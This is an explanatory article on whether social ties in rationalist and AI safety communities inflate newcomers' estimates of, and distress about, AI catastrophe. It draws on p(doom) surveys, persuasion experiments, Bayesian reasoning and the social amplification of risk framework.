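# Social amplification of fear of AI catastrophe in rationalist and AI safety communities

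## Rationalists, AI safety circles and the claim of amplified fear

The rationalist community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and LessWrong, the internet forum he founded in 2009. Its members try to reason more accurately, mainly using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. The community overlaps heavily with AI safety circles, the people who work on or study preventing harm from advanced AI, and with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Newcomers to any of these groups often hear the case for catastrophe from a friend, a housemate or a writer whom everyone around them admires. Some members suspect that this social setting leaves newcomers more convinced or more afraid of catastrophe than the arguments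 alone would.

In *Rat Traps*, Han traces the rationalist community to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog Yudkowsky contributed to before he started LessWrong. Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think, which members still treat as their founding text. He then wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through that story.

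Yudkowsky had also co-founded a research institute in 2000, at first to speed up the development of powerful AI. After looking into whether such a system might be dangerous, he decided he had been wrong to want it quickly. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works on the danger instead. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking, split off from it in 2012. Effective altruists have their own site for long posts and comment threads, the Effective Altruism Forum, and arguments about AI pass freely between it and LessWrong. AI risk was a central topic among rationalists from early on and became the dominant one around 2015, after a run of advances in machine learning.

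Berkeley, California, is the centre in person. MIRI and CFAR are both there, and so is Lighthaven, a former hotel with five buildings and a small park, which Metz (2025), in *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*, describes as the rationalists' de facto headquarters. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, runs Lighthaven too. In this scene colleagues are often housemates, friends or partners as well. Katja Grace started the research group AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, her boyfriend at the time, and two of their six housemates were among its first employees. When Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, reported on troubled groups at the community's edges, the interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. (Brennan is a rationalist, and thinks the community as a whole works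 remarkably well.)

Many people are much less involved in the community. Han read rationalist blogs for years from 2015 but never went to a meetup or took part on LessWrong. Any effect of the community should be weaker on a reader like Han than on someone who works, lives and dates within it.

### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The earliest known use of the term is a LessWrong comment from 2009, and newspapers began using it in 2023. "What's your p(doom)?" is an ordinary way to start a conversation at Bay Area parties. Public answers range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to above 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

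Rationalists like to put numbers on beliefs of all kinds because they think numbers expose disagreements that vaguer words would hide. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a short forum post, recommends asking people for their p(doom) as a way of sorting them. According to the post, an employee of a leading AI company who answers "less than 1%" probably does not know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". If the employee answers 80%, the conversation can go straight to what a person in that job should do. The post concedes that the number is not much use between two rationalists who both know the basics.

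Because of that sorting, a newcomer who has heard what people infer from a low answer has a reason to give a higher one, whatever they privately think. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that many people had begun to use a high figure to signal belonging, and that this corrupts honest discussion of the actual probabilities. If King is right, stated estimates can rise in a group while private ones stay the same, which would be hard to detect with a survey.

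A p(doom) figure is also ambiguous. One exchange under King's post uses the example of Bob, who thinks it 95% likely that AI will take control away from humanity but only 5% likely that it will kill everyone. When Alice asks for his p(doom), he says 5%, and she wrongly concludes that he expects humans to stay in control. The time frame can be unclear too, since some people mean this century and others never say. So when a newcomer's figure rises from 5% to 50% after a few months in Berkeley, part of the increase may come from learning what people there mean by "doom".

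### Raised estimates and raised distress

Ben Garfinkel (2022) states the worry about newcomers most clearly in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky had recently published "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction by AI as nearly certain. It seemed to Garfinkel that a fair number of people were now "more freaked out than they need to be", and that too much deference to a few very visible thinkers might be an important cause. He worried most about new members, who may defer more readily to famous figures and may not know how widely opinions in the field differ.

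Garfinkel thought some deference was reasonable, because the opinion of a respected person who has studied a question for years is evidence, especially to someone who knows little about it. But he thought people gave Yudkowsky's confidence more weight than his forecasting record justified. Most of the essay consisted of old predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considered overconfident, and he said that he had picked the bad ones. He offered less evidence about newcomers themselves, only a personal impression and some anecdotes that he found worrying but did not describe.

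His phrase "more freaked out" covers both the claim that social surroundings raise people's estimates of the risk and the claim that they raise people's distress. The two are easy to confuse because a person who comes to expect catastrophe will often be upset about it, but either can be true without the other. Since 1988, researchers who study public reactions to hazards have had a general account of how groups strengthen or weaken warnings, called the social amplification of risk framework.

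An invented newcomer, Ruth, puts her p(doom) at 5% when she first reads about the subject. She gets a job at an AI safety organisation where most of her colleagues say 50% or more, and a year later she says 50% too. She has heard no new arguments, and her estimate has risen only because she finds it hard to believe that so many clever people are wrong. She sleeps well, enjoys her work and seldom thinks about AI at weekends. Owen, also invented, starts at 2% and is still at 2% a year later, but he now lies awake most nights after moving into a house where the others talk over dinner about the children they have decided not to have.

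Ruth's surroundings raised her estimate of the risk without affecting her mood, while Owen's made him more distressed without changing his estimate. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. Ruth's colleagues may know things she does not, which would make some of the increase in her estimate reasonable, and a 2% chance that everyone dies is a fair reason for Owen to feel some fear. The dispute is over any share of an estimate, or of distress, that neither the arguments nor independent testimony can account for.

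Some real people who put a high probability on AI catastrophe are calm about it. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* introduces an article for which Brennan interviewed people who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to arrive soon and are relaxed about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, a Lightcone board member with multiple sclerosis, described AI as a third terminal condition on top of that illness and old age. He said he did not worry much about the illness because the robots would probably get him first. A reader replied that he could not sympathise at all. The reader drew comfort from the thought that people would remember his work after his death, and extinction would take that away.

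A community can also improve someone's mood while convincing them that the stakes are enormous. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community and moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He told Brennan that his mood rose sharply there. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the whole reachable future depended on his learning to program. He added that nobody could keep this up for ever, and that people burn out on it. Still, for a time his surroundings gave him both an alarming belief and better mental health, which suggests that distress does not simply follow from a person's estimate of the risk.

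Other members have found the belief very hard to bear. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everything and everyone you value within a decade or two. A person could feel this distress about the expected outcome itself after reading alone, and whether friends worsen or ease it is a separate question.

### Three channels and their rivals

People who think these communities' social surroundings amplify fear point to three channels. The first is shared housing, where a newcomer may hear about AI risk at breakfast from the same people who discuss it at work.

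In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) compares talk about AI doom on the online forum LessWrong and in the circles around it to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but actually repeats in a loop. Valentine, who credits the comparison to a friend, suspects that the talk works somewhat like this, with the end sounding closer and the mood more urgent each year. Valentine grants that AI has really advanced. This is where the comparison is weakest, because talk would also grow more urgent if the danger were in fact getting closer.

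Another channel, the one that troubled Garfinkel, is repeated exposure to prominent pessimists. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%. A newcomer can come across those figures in the book, then in a podcast, then from a housemate who heard the podcast. Yudkowsky does not seem to seek this sort of influence over the community's daily life. Brennan reports that he has kept his distance from community-building since Benton House and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But newcomers can defer to him without ever meeting him. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed, said that rationalists do let others think for them, though not the usual authorities.

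Two other explanations would also account for the high estimates and the anxious newcomers. One is that the arguments are good, so people who study them have reason to become more worried, and friends and forums only point them to the reading. A newcomer's estimate may also go up because the technology has changed. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* says that events in April 2022 led many people to become much more pessimistic in their expectations. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" appeared that same month, so anyone who became gloomier that spring may have been reacting to the state of AI, to his post, or to both.

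The other is selection, since the communities attract people who already worry. Someone who finds human extinction a gripping subject is more likely to finish the Sequences and attend a meetup than someone who finds it silly. Selection could account for distress too. Brennan argues that the Sequences seem to promise a way of thinking that will solve all your problems, and that this promise appeals most to people whose problems are serious. Most members of the troubled groups Brennan looked into were in precarious positions, and many were mentally ill, traumatised or short of money for rent. These groups were the worst corners of the community, and the average newcomer is surely better off. But if even a modest number of newcomers arrive anxious, a visitor who meets anxious people at a Berkeley gathering learns little about whether the community made them anxious.

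These explanations can all be partly true of the same person, and none of them settles whether AI is dangerous. Someone who picks up a 40% estimate from their housemates has a poor reason for believing it, but the estimate may still be about right.

### The available evidence

Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring people before and after they join. If selection explains most of the fear, newcomers should arrive with high estimates of the risk that then barely change. If the arguments explain it, people who read the same material alone should end up about as worried as people who read it in company. If social influence contributes, estimates should rise more among those who joined than among solitary readers. Distress would need to be measured separately. A search of research preprints found no study that measured newcomers before and after they joined, with or without a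 comparison group. Such a study may exist, because the search did not cover medical databases, forum posts or the surveys that introductory AI safety courses give their students.

The existing evidence is of three kinds. The first comes from controlled psychology experiments on how warnings, opinions and moods pass between people. These experiments can establish cause because the experimenter decides who hears what from whom, but the participants were nearly always discussing something other than AI and had often only just met.

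Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field takes this as a sign that limited knowledge of AI safety's core ideas shapes how people judge the risk. That may well be so, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and doing so tends to bring them into contact with others who are worried. Because the survey questioned each person only once, it cannot show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. The respondents were also established experts, so the results may not apply to young people who are new to these communities.

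First-hand accounts come from the people in question and sometimes follow them over time, but the writers are self-selected, and it is hard to tell which of their reasons actually influenced them. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an example. Its author had debated Liron Shapira, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at roughly 50%, and afterwards published his own estimate, which he now gives as 3.38%. The debate evidently did not bring him close to Shapira's figure. A little over a year later, his estimate was 17.42%, and he wrote this second post to explain why. The increase might reflect the reasons he lists or another year among people who talk about the subject constantly, and he is not well placed to say how much each contributed.

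## What the arguments alone would justify

Saying that a newcomer is too worried about AI assumes that some lower level of worry would be justified. A reasonable standard is the probability of catastrophe that the arguments support, adjusted for what the newcomer can fairly infer from informed people believing those arguments. Bayes' rule can combine the two, and the calculation is easiest in odds.

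### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a dog is three times as likely to bark on a night with a burglar as on a night without one, hearing it bark triples the odds of a burglar.

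Priya, a hypothetical newcomer, initially puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%, then spends a month reading the arguments for it. Clever people can make a good case for many false claims, so she does not treat a good case as proof. But this one stands up to her questions better than she expected, and she judges that she would be four times as likely to find a case this strong if the danger were real as if it were not. Her odds rise from 1:49 to 4:49, which is a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%.

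Priya then meets a researcher who has studied the subject for years and is worried about it. His worry is also evidence, because he would be more likely to worry if the danger were real. But he might worry anyway, since people who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field, so she gives his opinion a likelihood ratio of only 2. Her odds rise to 8 to 49, a probability of about 14%.

That 2 should cover only what the researcher adds to the reading she has already done. He may know of experiments she has not heard about, or he may have searched for flaws in the arguments and found none. If he read the same essays and trusted them, his opinion should barely change hers. A second researcher who took his view from the first adds nothing, though she could easily count his opinion as separate evidence.

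Because evidence multiplies odds, its effects add up if you take logarithms. In base 2, one unit is one doubling of the odds. Priya starts at about −5.6, the arguments add 2 and the researcher adds 1, which brings her to −2.6. The excess in her estimate is whatever remains after subtracting all of that from the figure she actually states:

excess = log-odds of stated estimate − log-odds of starting estimate − log of the arguments' ratio − log of the independent testimony's ratio

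If she tells her friends 14%, the excess is zero. If she tells them 50%, which has log-odds of zero, the excess is 2.6 doublings. She is then talking as if she had another piece of evidence, which she doesn't have, that is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If she says 5%, the excess is negative, about −1.6 doublings, and she is less worried than her evidence supports.

Measuring changes in belief in percentage points would be misleading here. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 50% to 67%, although the second change looks much larger.

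Ruth, the invented newcomer who went from 5% to 50% in a year without hearing a new argument, multiplied her odds by 19. Only her colleagues' views could justify that increase. If four colleagues had reached their views independently, and each view had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would justify a factor of 16 and leave almost no excess. If all four had taken their view from one essay, most of her increase would be excess.

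### Difficulties with the definition

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of the case for AI catastrophe, so Priya's four is not based on data. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly argues that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

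How much of someone's fear seems excessive depends heavily on how strong one thinks the arguments are. Suppose Priya says 50%. A friend who thinks the arguments deserve a ratio of 25 would expect her to be at about 50%, and sees no excess. Another friend, who thinks the arguments are worthless and gives them a ratio of 1, would expect about 4%, and sees an excess of about 46 percentage points. The two friends agree on everything Priya has read, heard and said. They disagree about whether her new circle has inflated her estimate because they disagree about the arguments for AI risk.

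Careful discussion does not reliably settle that disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither side moved much towards the other, and they finished roughly 20 percentage points apart. If people who had set out to understand each other's reasons could not agree on how strong the arguments were, an observer is unlikely to be able to determine the correct ratio for a newcomer.

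A newcomer also can't just give each argument a likelihood ratio and multiply them. One reply to the LessWrong post *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* points out that the ratios are not independent. Several of the arguments rest on the same premise, for instance that AI will become far more capable than people. If Priya gave each of ten arguments a ratio of 2 and multiplied them, her estimate would rise from 2% to 95%, mostly because she had counted the same idea repeatedly.

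It is also hard to separate an argument from the person who makes it. Few newcomers can check every step of an argument about how machine learning systems acquire goals, so they take some steps on trust and trust some speakers more than others. The mathematician Gowers (2026) describes a cautious response to this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had just received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers had worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and had thought about the question much more than he had, so he decided that it was time to think about it.

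Gowers thus used other people's worry as a reason to look at the arguments, which seems sensible. But he would read them knowing that a Fields medallist had changed career because of them. A newcomer who reads an essay because everyone in the house admires its author is in the same position, and could not say afterwards how much of the ratio came from the essay.

The definition does not work for distress, because no amount of distress is correct for a given estimate. Matthew Gray, who expects AI to kill him before his illness does, and the writer who described the crushing weight of expected loss react differently, but the difference is not one of arithmetic. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) observes that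 the same public goes to work and uses chatbots. Almost anyone who loses sleep over AI is overreacting by the standard of that public, which itself seems to feel too little by the standard of people who have thought hard about losing their children.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who hold the same estimate in different surroundings. Owen, the other invented newcomer, kept his estimate at 2% but began to lie awake after moving into a house with gloomy dinner conversation. A researcher could find other people with a 2% estimate whose housemates never mention AI. If people in houses like Owen's sleep worse, their estimates cannot be the reason, and nobody has to decide how much sleep a person should lose over a 2% risk.

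Anxious people may choose such houses, so the researcher should also match people on how anxious they were before. Everyone must also mean the same thing by 2%. Comparing people who read the arguments alone with people who read them in a group would show how much the group changed their estimates, but the solitary readers' estimates might be the ones that were too low.

### Experiments with arguments and headlines

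In 2024, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, tested whether reading arguments for AI risk changed how members of the American public estimated that risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the study, which tested ten arguments in four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated again.

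In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer as before, 20% went up and 15% went down. On average, p(doom) rose by about 1.3%. If that means percentage points, the rise from the starting average of 24% amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. This is far below Priya's ratio of four, though one short argument is much less than a month's reading.

Some of the movement in estimates was probably noise. As a control, AI Impacts told participants that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and presented this as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

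The argument from expert opinion raised participants' risk estimates the least. A reader suggested this was because it implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, and most participants had started higher than that. Hearing what experts think can therefore calm people who are more worried than those experts, but a newcomer in Berkeley is more likely to hear an estimate of 50%.

In the first, smaller poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The sample was small, but the result makes "the arguments alone" hard to define, because what the arguments justify depends partly on whether anyone supplies the counterarguments.

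In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments on a much larger sample of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, ratings in the third experiment rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

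Random assignment and the large sample make it fairly safe to say that the headlines caused the change. The change is harder to translate into p(doom), because the capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that answers mixed likelihood with severity. Participants also kept rating present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise argue that talk of lost jobs and damaged mental health raises public concern, while talk of extinction fails to hold people's attention.

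Experts were even harder to persuade. In the survey of AI experts that linked low concern with low knowledge of safety, Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and asked for their views on nine statements before and afterwards. One reading was a vivid near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Participants found an extract by Stuart Russell the most convincing, but Russell wrote a leading AI textbook, so this could reflect his reasoning, his reputation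 or both.

These people all read alone, whereas Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that future AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

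The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. They also became more confident. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Since the groups started with similar estimates, the newcomers' increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The same ratio would raise a 2% estimate only to just over 3%.

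This is the closest we have to a measurement of how newcomers respond to a famous pessimist in person, and the audience shifted their estimates more than AI Impacts' solitary readers did. The difference should not be credited to the social setting, because the Harvard audience heard an hour of argument while the readers got one short passage, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title. There was also no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him. A better test would be cheap because a recording of the event is public. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch it alone or in a full room, then compare their estimates.

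### Stated p(doom) in different groups

Surveys can compare estimates inside these communities with everyone else's, but a large gap would not necessarily measure how far the fear exceeds what the arguments justify. A search found no recent p(doom) figures from the surveys of LessWrong users and effective altruists. The closest substitute is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, which covers 59 attendees of a small summit on existential risk.

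The most recent figures for AI experts in general come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The standard figure for AI researchers comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered the question below.

| Group and date | What they estimated | Answer | Source |
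|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | An AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Future AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16% | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
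| US public, 2024 | Very advanced AI causing extinction or substantial disempowerment | Median 11%, mean 24% | *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* |
| US adults, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |

The available figure for superforecasters is also dated. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2023, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100 was about 2%, compared with 12% for specialists.

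The safety leaders' estimates are high, but few rows in the table are based on the same question. The leaders' question did not mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of the risk to the broader effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another thought extinction less than 10% likely and permanent disempowerment much more likely. Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years, but a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic.

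Individual researchers' figures vary in the same way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, including Hubinger's figure for the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the question. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. People who gave it as a 1-in-X chance had a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. No gap between groups in the table is nearly that large. Framing may also push answers up. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial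 Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 researcher survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the survey's questions were written from a doomer's point of view.

Even the order of the groups changes with the question. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. The public gave the lowest estimate here, but The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

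Even if everyone had answered the same well-worded question on the same day, a gap between 25% for safety leaders and 5% for AI researchers, about a sixfold difference in odds, would not by itself show excess. Measuring excess requires each person's starting estimate, the strength of the arguments they know and the independent testimony they have heard, and a survey of stated estimates records none of these. Safety leaders' estimates could be higher because of selection or better arguments. The researchers' estimate might also be too low, because people who build AI for a living have reasons to think well of it.

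A reader of the safety leaders' survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of views, and had given them memos by central members of that cluster to read. He thought that presenting their answers as what leaders in the field think created an echo chamber. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The exchange was mainly about which dangers deserve more resources, but the same selection would affect the p(doom) figures.

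A smaller gap within the field is just as hard to interpret. In a 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the median answers to two questions about existential risk were 20% and 30%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post noted that people at MIRI had given much higher estimates than the rest of the 44 respondents. Working together could have raised their estimates, but selection and long study of the arguments could also explain the gap.

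The missing comparison is a reader who knows the whole literature but has no social ties to the community, and language models may not provide it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The typical answer was about 10%, twice the researchers' median. But the models learned from text in which thousands of people state their own p(doom), and their developers then trained them further in how to answer questions. Their 10% could easily be an average of what people say, which would include the effects of social influence on those people.

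## How warnings change as people pass them on

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so newcomers learn about the danger from other people, such as essayists, reporters and friends who have read the essayists. Each decides what to repeat and how to word it. If they tend to repeat the frightening parts, a newcomer may end up with a higher estimate of the risk than the original arguments justify, even if nobody exaggerates on purpose.

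*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) introduced the framework of that name, which describes this kind of process and was meant to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm. The paper's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and increased public opposition to nuclear power.

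### The social amplification of risk framework

In the framework, the process starts with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. Pieces of information about the hazard, called signals, reach most people through amplification stations. A station is a person, group or institution that receives a signal, changes it and passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues list scientists, the bodies that manage risks, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, networks of friends and colleagues, and government agencies. Everyone who hears the signal is a station too, because they may tell someone else.

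People at a station take in only part of what they hear and interpret it, often using mental shortcuts. They judge the result by their values, talk it over with friends to check that they have understood it, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act on it. They can alter a warning both when they interpret it and when they put it into their own words. Despite the framework's name, stations can also weaken a signal, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples of dangers the public took too lightly include smoking and radon in homes.

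People's responses to a warning have effects of their own, which can spread widely. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. These effects can even change the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

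Kasperson and colleagues divide amplification into two stages, the transfer of information and society's response. During the transfer, a warning tends to grow if people hear a lot about it, experts argue over it in public, the reports are dramatic, or the words call up strong images, as "nuclear" calls up mushroom clouds. Heavy coverage can frighten people even when it is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out alarming ones.

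As society responds, people simplify what they have heard and often interpret it in line with the views of their social groups. Some places and technologies acquire a stigma. The response also depends heavily on what an event seems to reveal about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more public alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people understand trains but take the reactor accident as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

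The framework describes amplification better than it predicts it. Any station may strengthen or weaken a warning, so almost any outcome fits. Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal "fledgling". They also rejected the idea that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. Anyone who uses the framework to argue that newcomers are too afraid therefore needs a separate standard for how much fear the evidence justifies.

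### A forum, a house and an admired writer

An admired writer such as Yudkowsky counts as an opinion leader in this framework. Kasperson and colleagues thought a prestigious source could make up for a lack of factual content, at least in the short run. So a newcomer may give a famous writer's unexplained p(doom) as much weight as an argument.

LessWrong works partly like a newspaper and partly like a circle of friends. Readers vote on posts, which helps determine which ones a newcomer sees, and they argue about them publicly in the comments. Kasperson and colleagues expected disputes between experts to increase worry about a hazard that people already fear, because the experts seem not to understand it. A newcomer who watches two respected researchers argue over whether the risk is 5% or 50% could easily become more worried. But a comment thread also puts objections next to the warning, which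 a headline doesn't do.

A group house is one of the networks of friends and colleagues we check our impressions against, and the people in these networks tend to share our outlook. A housemate's summary of a long essay at dinner may be all the others ever hear of it, and nobody keeps a record of what was said. In Berkeley, the amplification stations also overlap. One person can work on AI safety, comment on LessWrong and live in a group house, so a newcomer may hear that person's version of a warning in all three settings.

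### Experiments with chains of people

In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier had people pass information along chains of ten, as in the game of telephone. The initial information covered both the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. As the messages moved down the chains, they became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from one chain to another.

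As participants passed the message on, they preserved the sense of how risky the substance was better than they preserved the facts. They changed the message to fit what they already thought, and the changed version influenced the next person's judgement. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* describes the same tendency, in which people pass on information that agrees with their first impression of a risk and neglect the rest. Someone who already distrusts triclosan might mention a possible harm and forget a benefit.

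Moussaïd and his colleagues then built this mechanism into computer simulations. Small biases in people's judgements tended to grow as messages circulated, even when the original message contradicted those biases. In principle, a slightly worried group could become very worried after receiving a reassuring text, and a fairly calm one could become complacent after a warning.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether amplification is stronger for a dread risk, a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, through social media groups and public places linked to universities in Britain and Luxembourg. Seven chains of participants passed on messages about nuclear energy, the high-dread topic, and seven about food additives. The difference in concern between the topics was fairly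 modest, averaging 48 out of 100 for a new nuclear plant nearby and 36 for an increase in food additives.

The first person in each chain read four articles that presented both dangers and advantages, then wrote a message for the next person. The second to fifth people each saw only the message from the person before them. After the fifth person, the chain split into two branches of three people. The first person in one branch read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message, while the first person in the other read only the message. The experimenter and five helpers who did not know the study's purpose separately counted the positive and negative statements in all 154 messages.

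At each step in the nuclear chains, the next writer had a 37% chance of dropping a given statement and a 43% chance of distorting it. Messages also became more negative the further they travelled. Across all positions, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. After taking part, participants rated their topic an average of 13 points riskier out of 100.

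Seeing the original articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. The distortion rate was 20% for those who saw them and 61% for those who did not. But in the nuclear chains, the sixth person's messages were still more negative than the first person's, whether or not the sixth person had seen the articles.

People who said they knew more about their topic wrote less negative messages and changed their own minds less. Among the most knowledgeable third, the correlation between the negativity of the message they received and the rise in their perceived risk was 0.34, compared with 0.41 and 0.54 in the other two thirds. However, Jagiello and Hills found no significant sign that knowledge weakened the link between how negative a message people received and how negative a message they wrote.

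### Limits of the experiments

The evidence that dread makes amplification worse is fairly weak. Messages became significantly more negative along the nuclear chains and not along the food ones, but the two trends did not differ significantly when tested directly. Perceived risk also rose by about the same amount for both topics. Only seven people per topic reread the articles, so Jagiello and Hills could have missed a moderate benefit from rereading.

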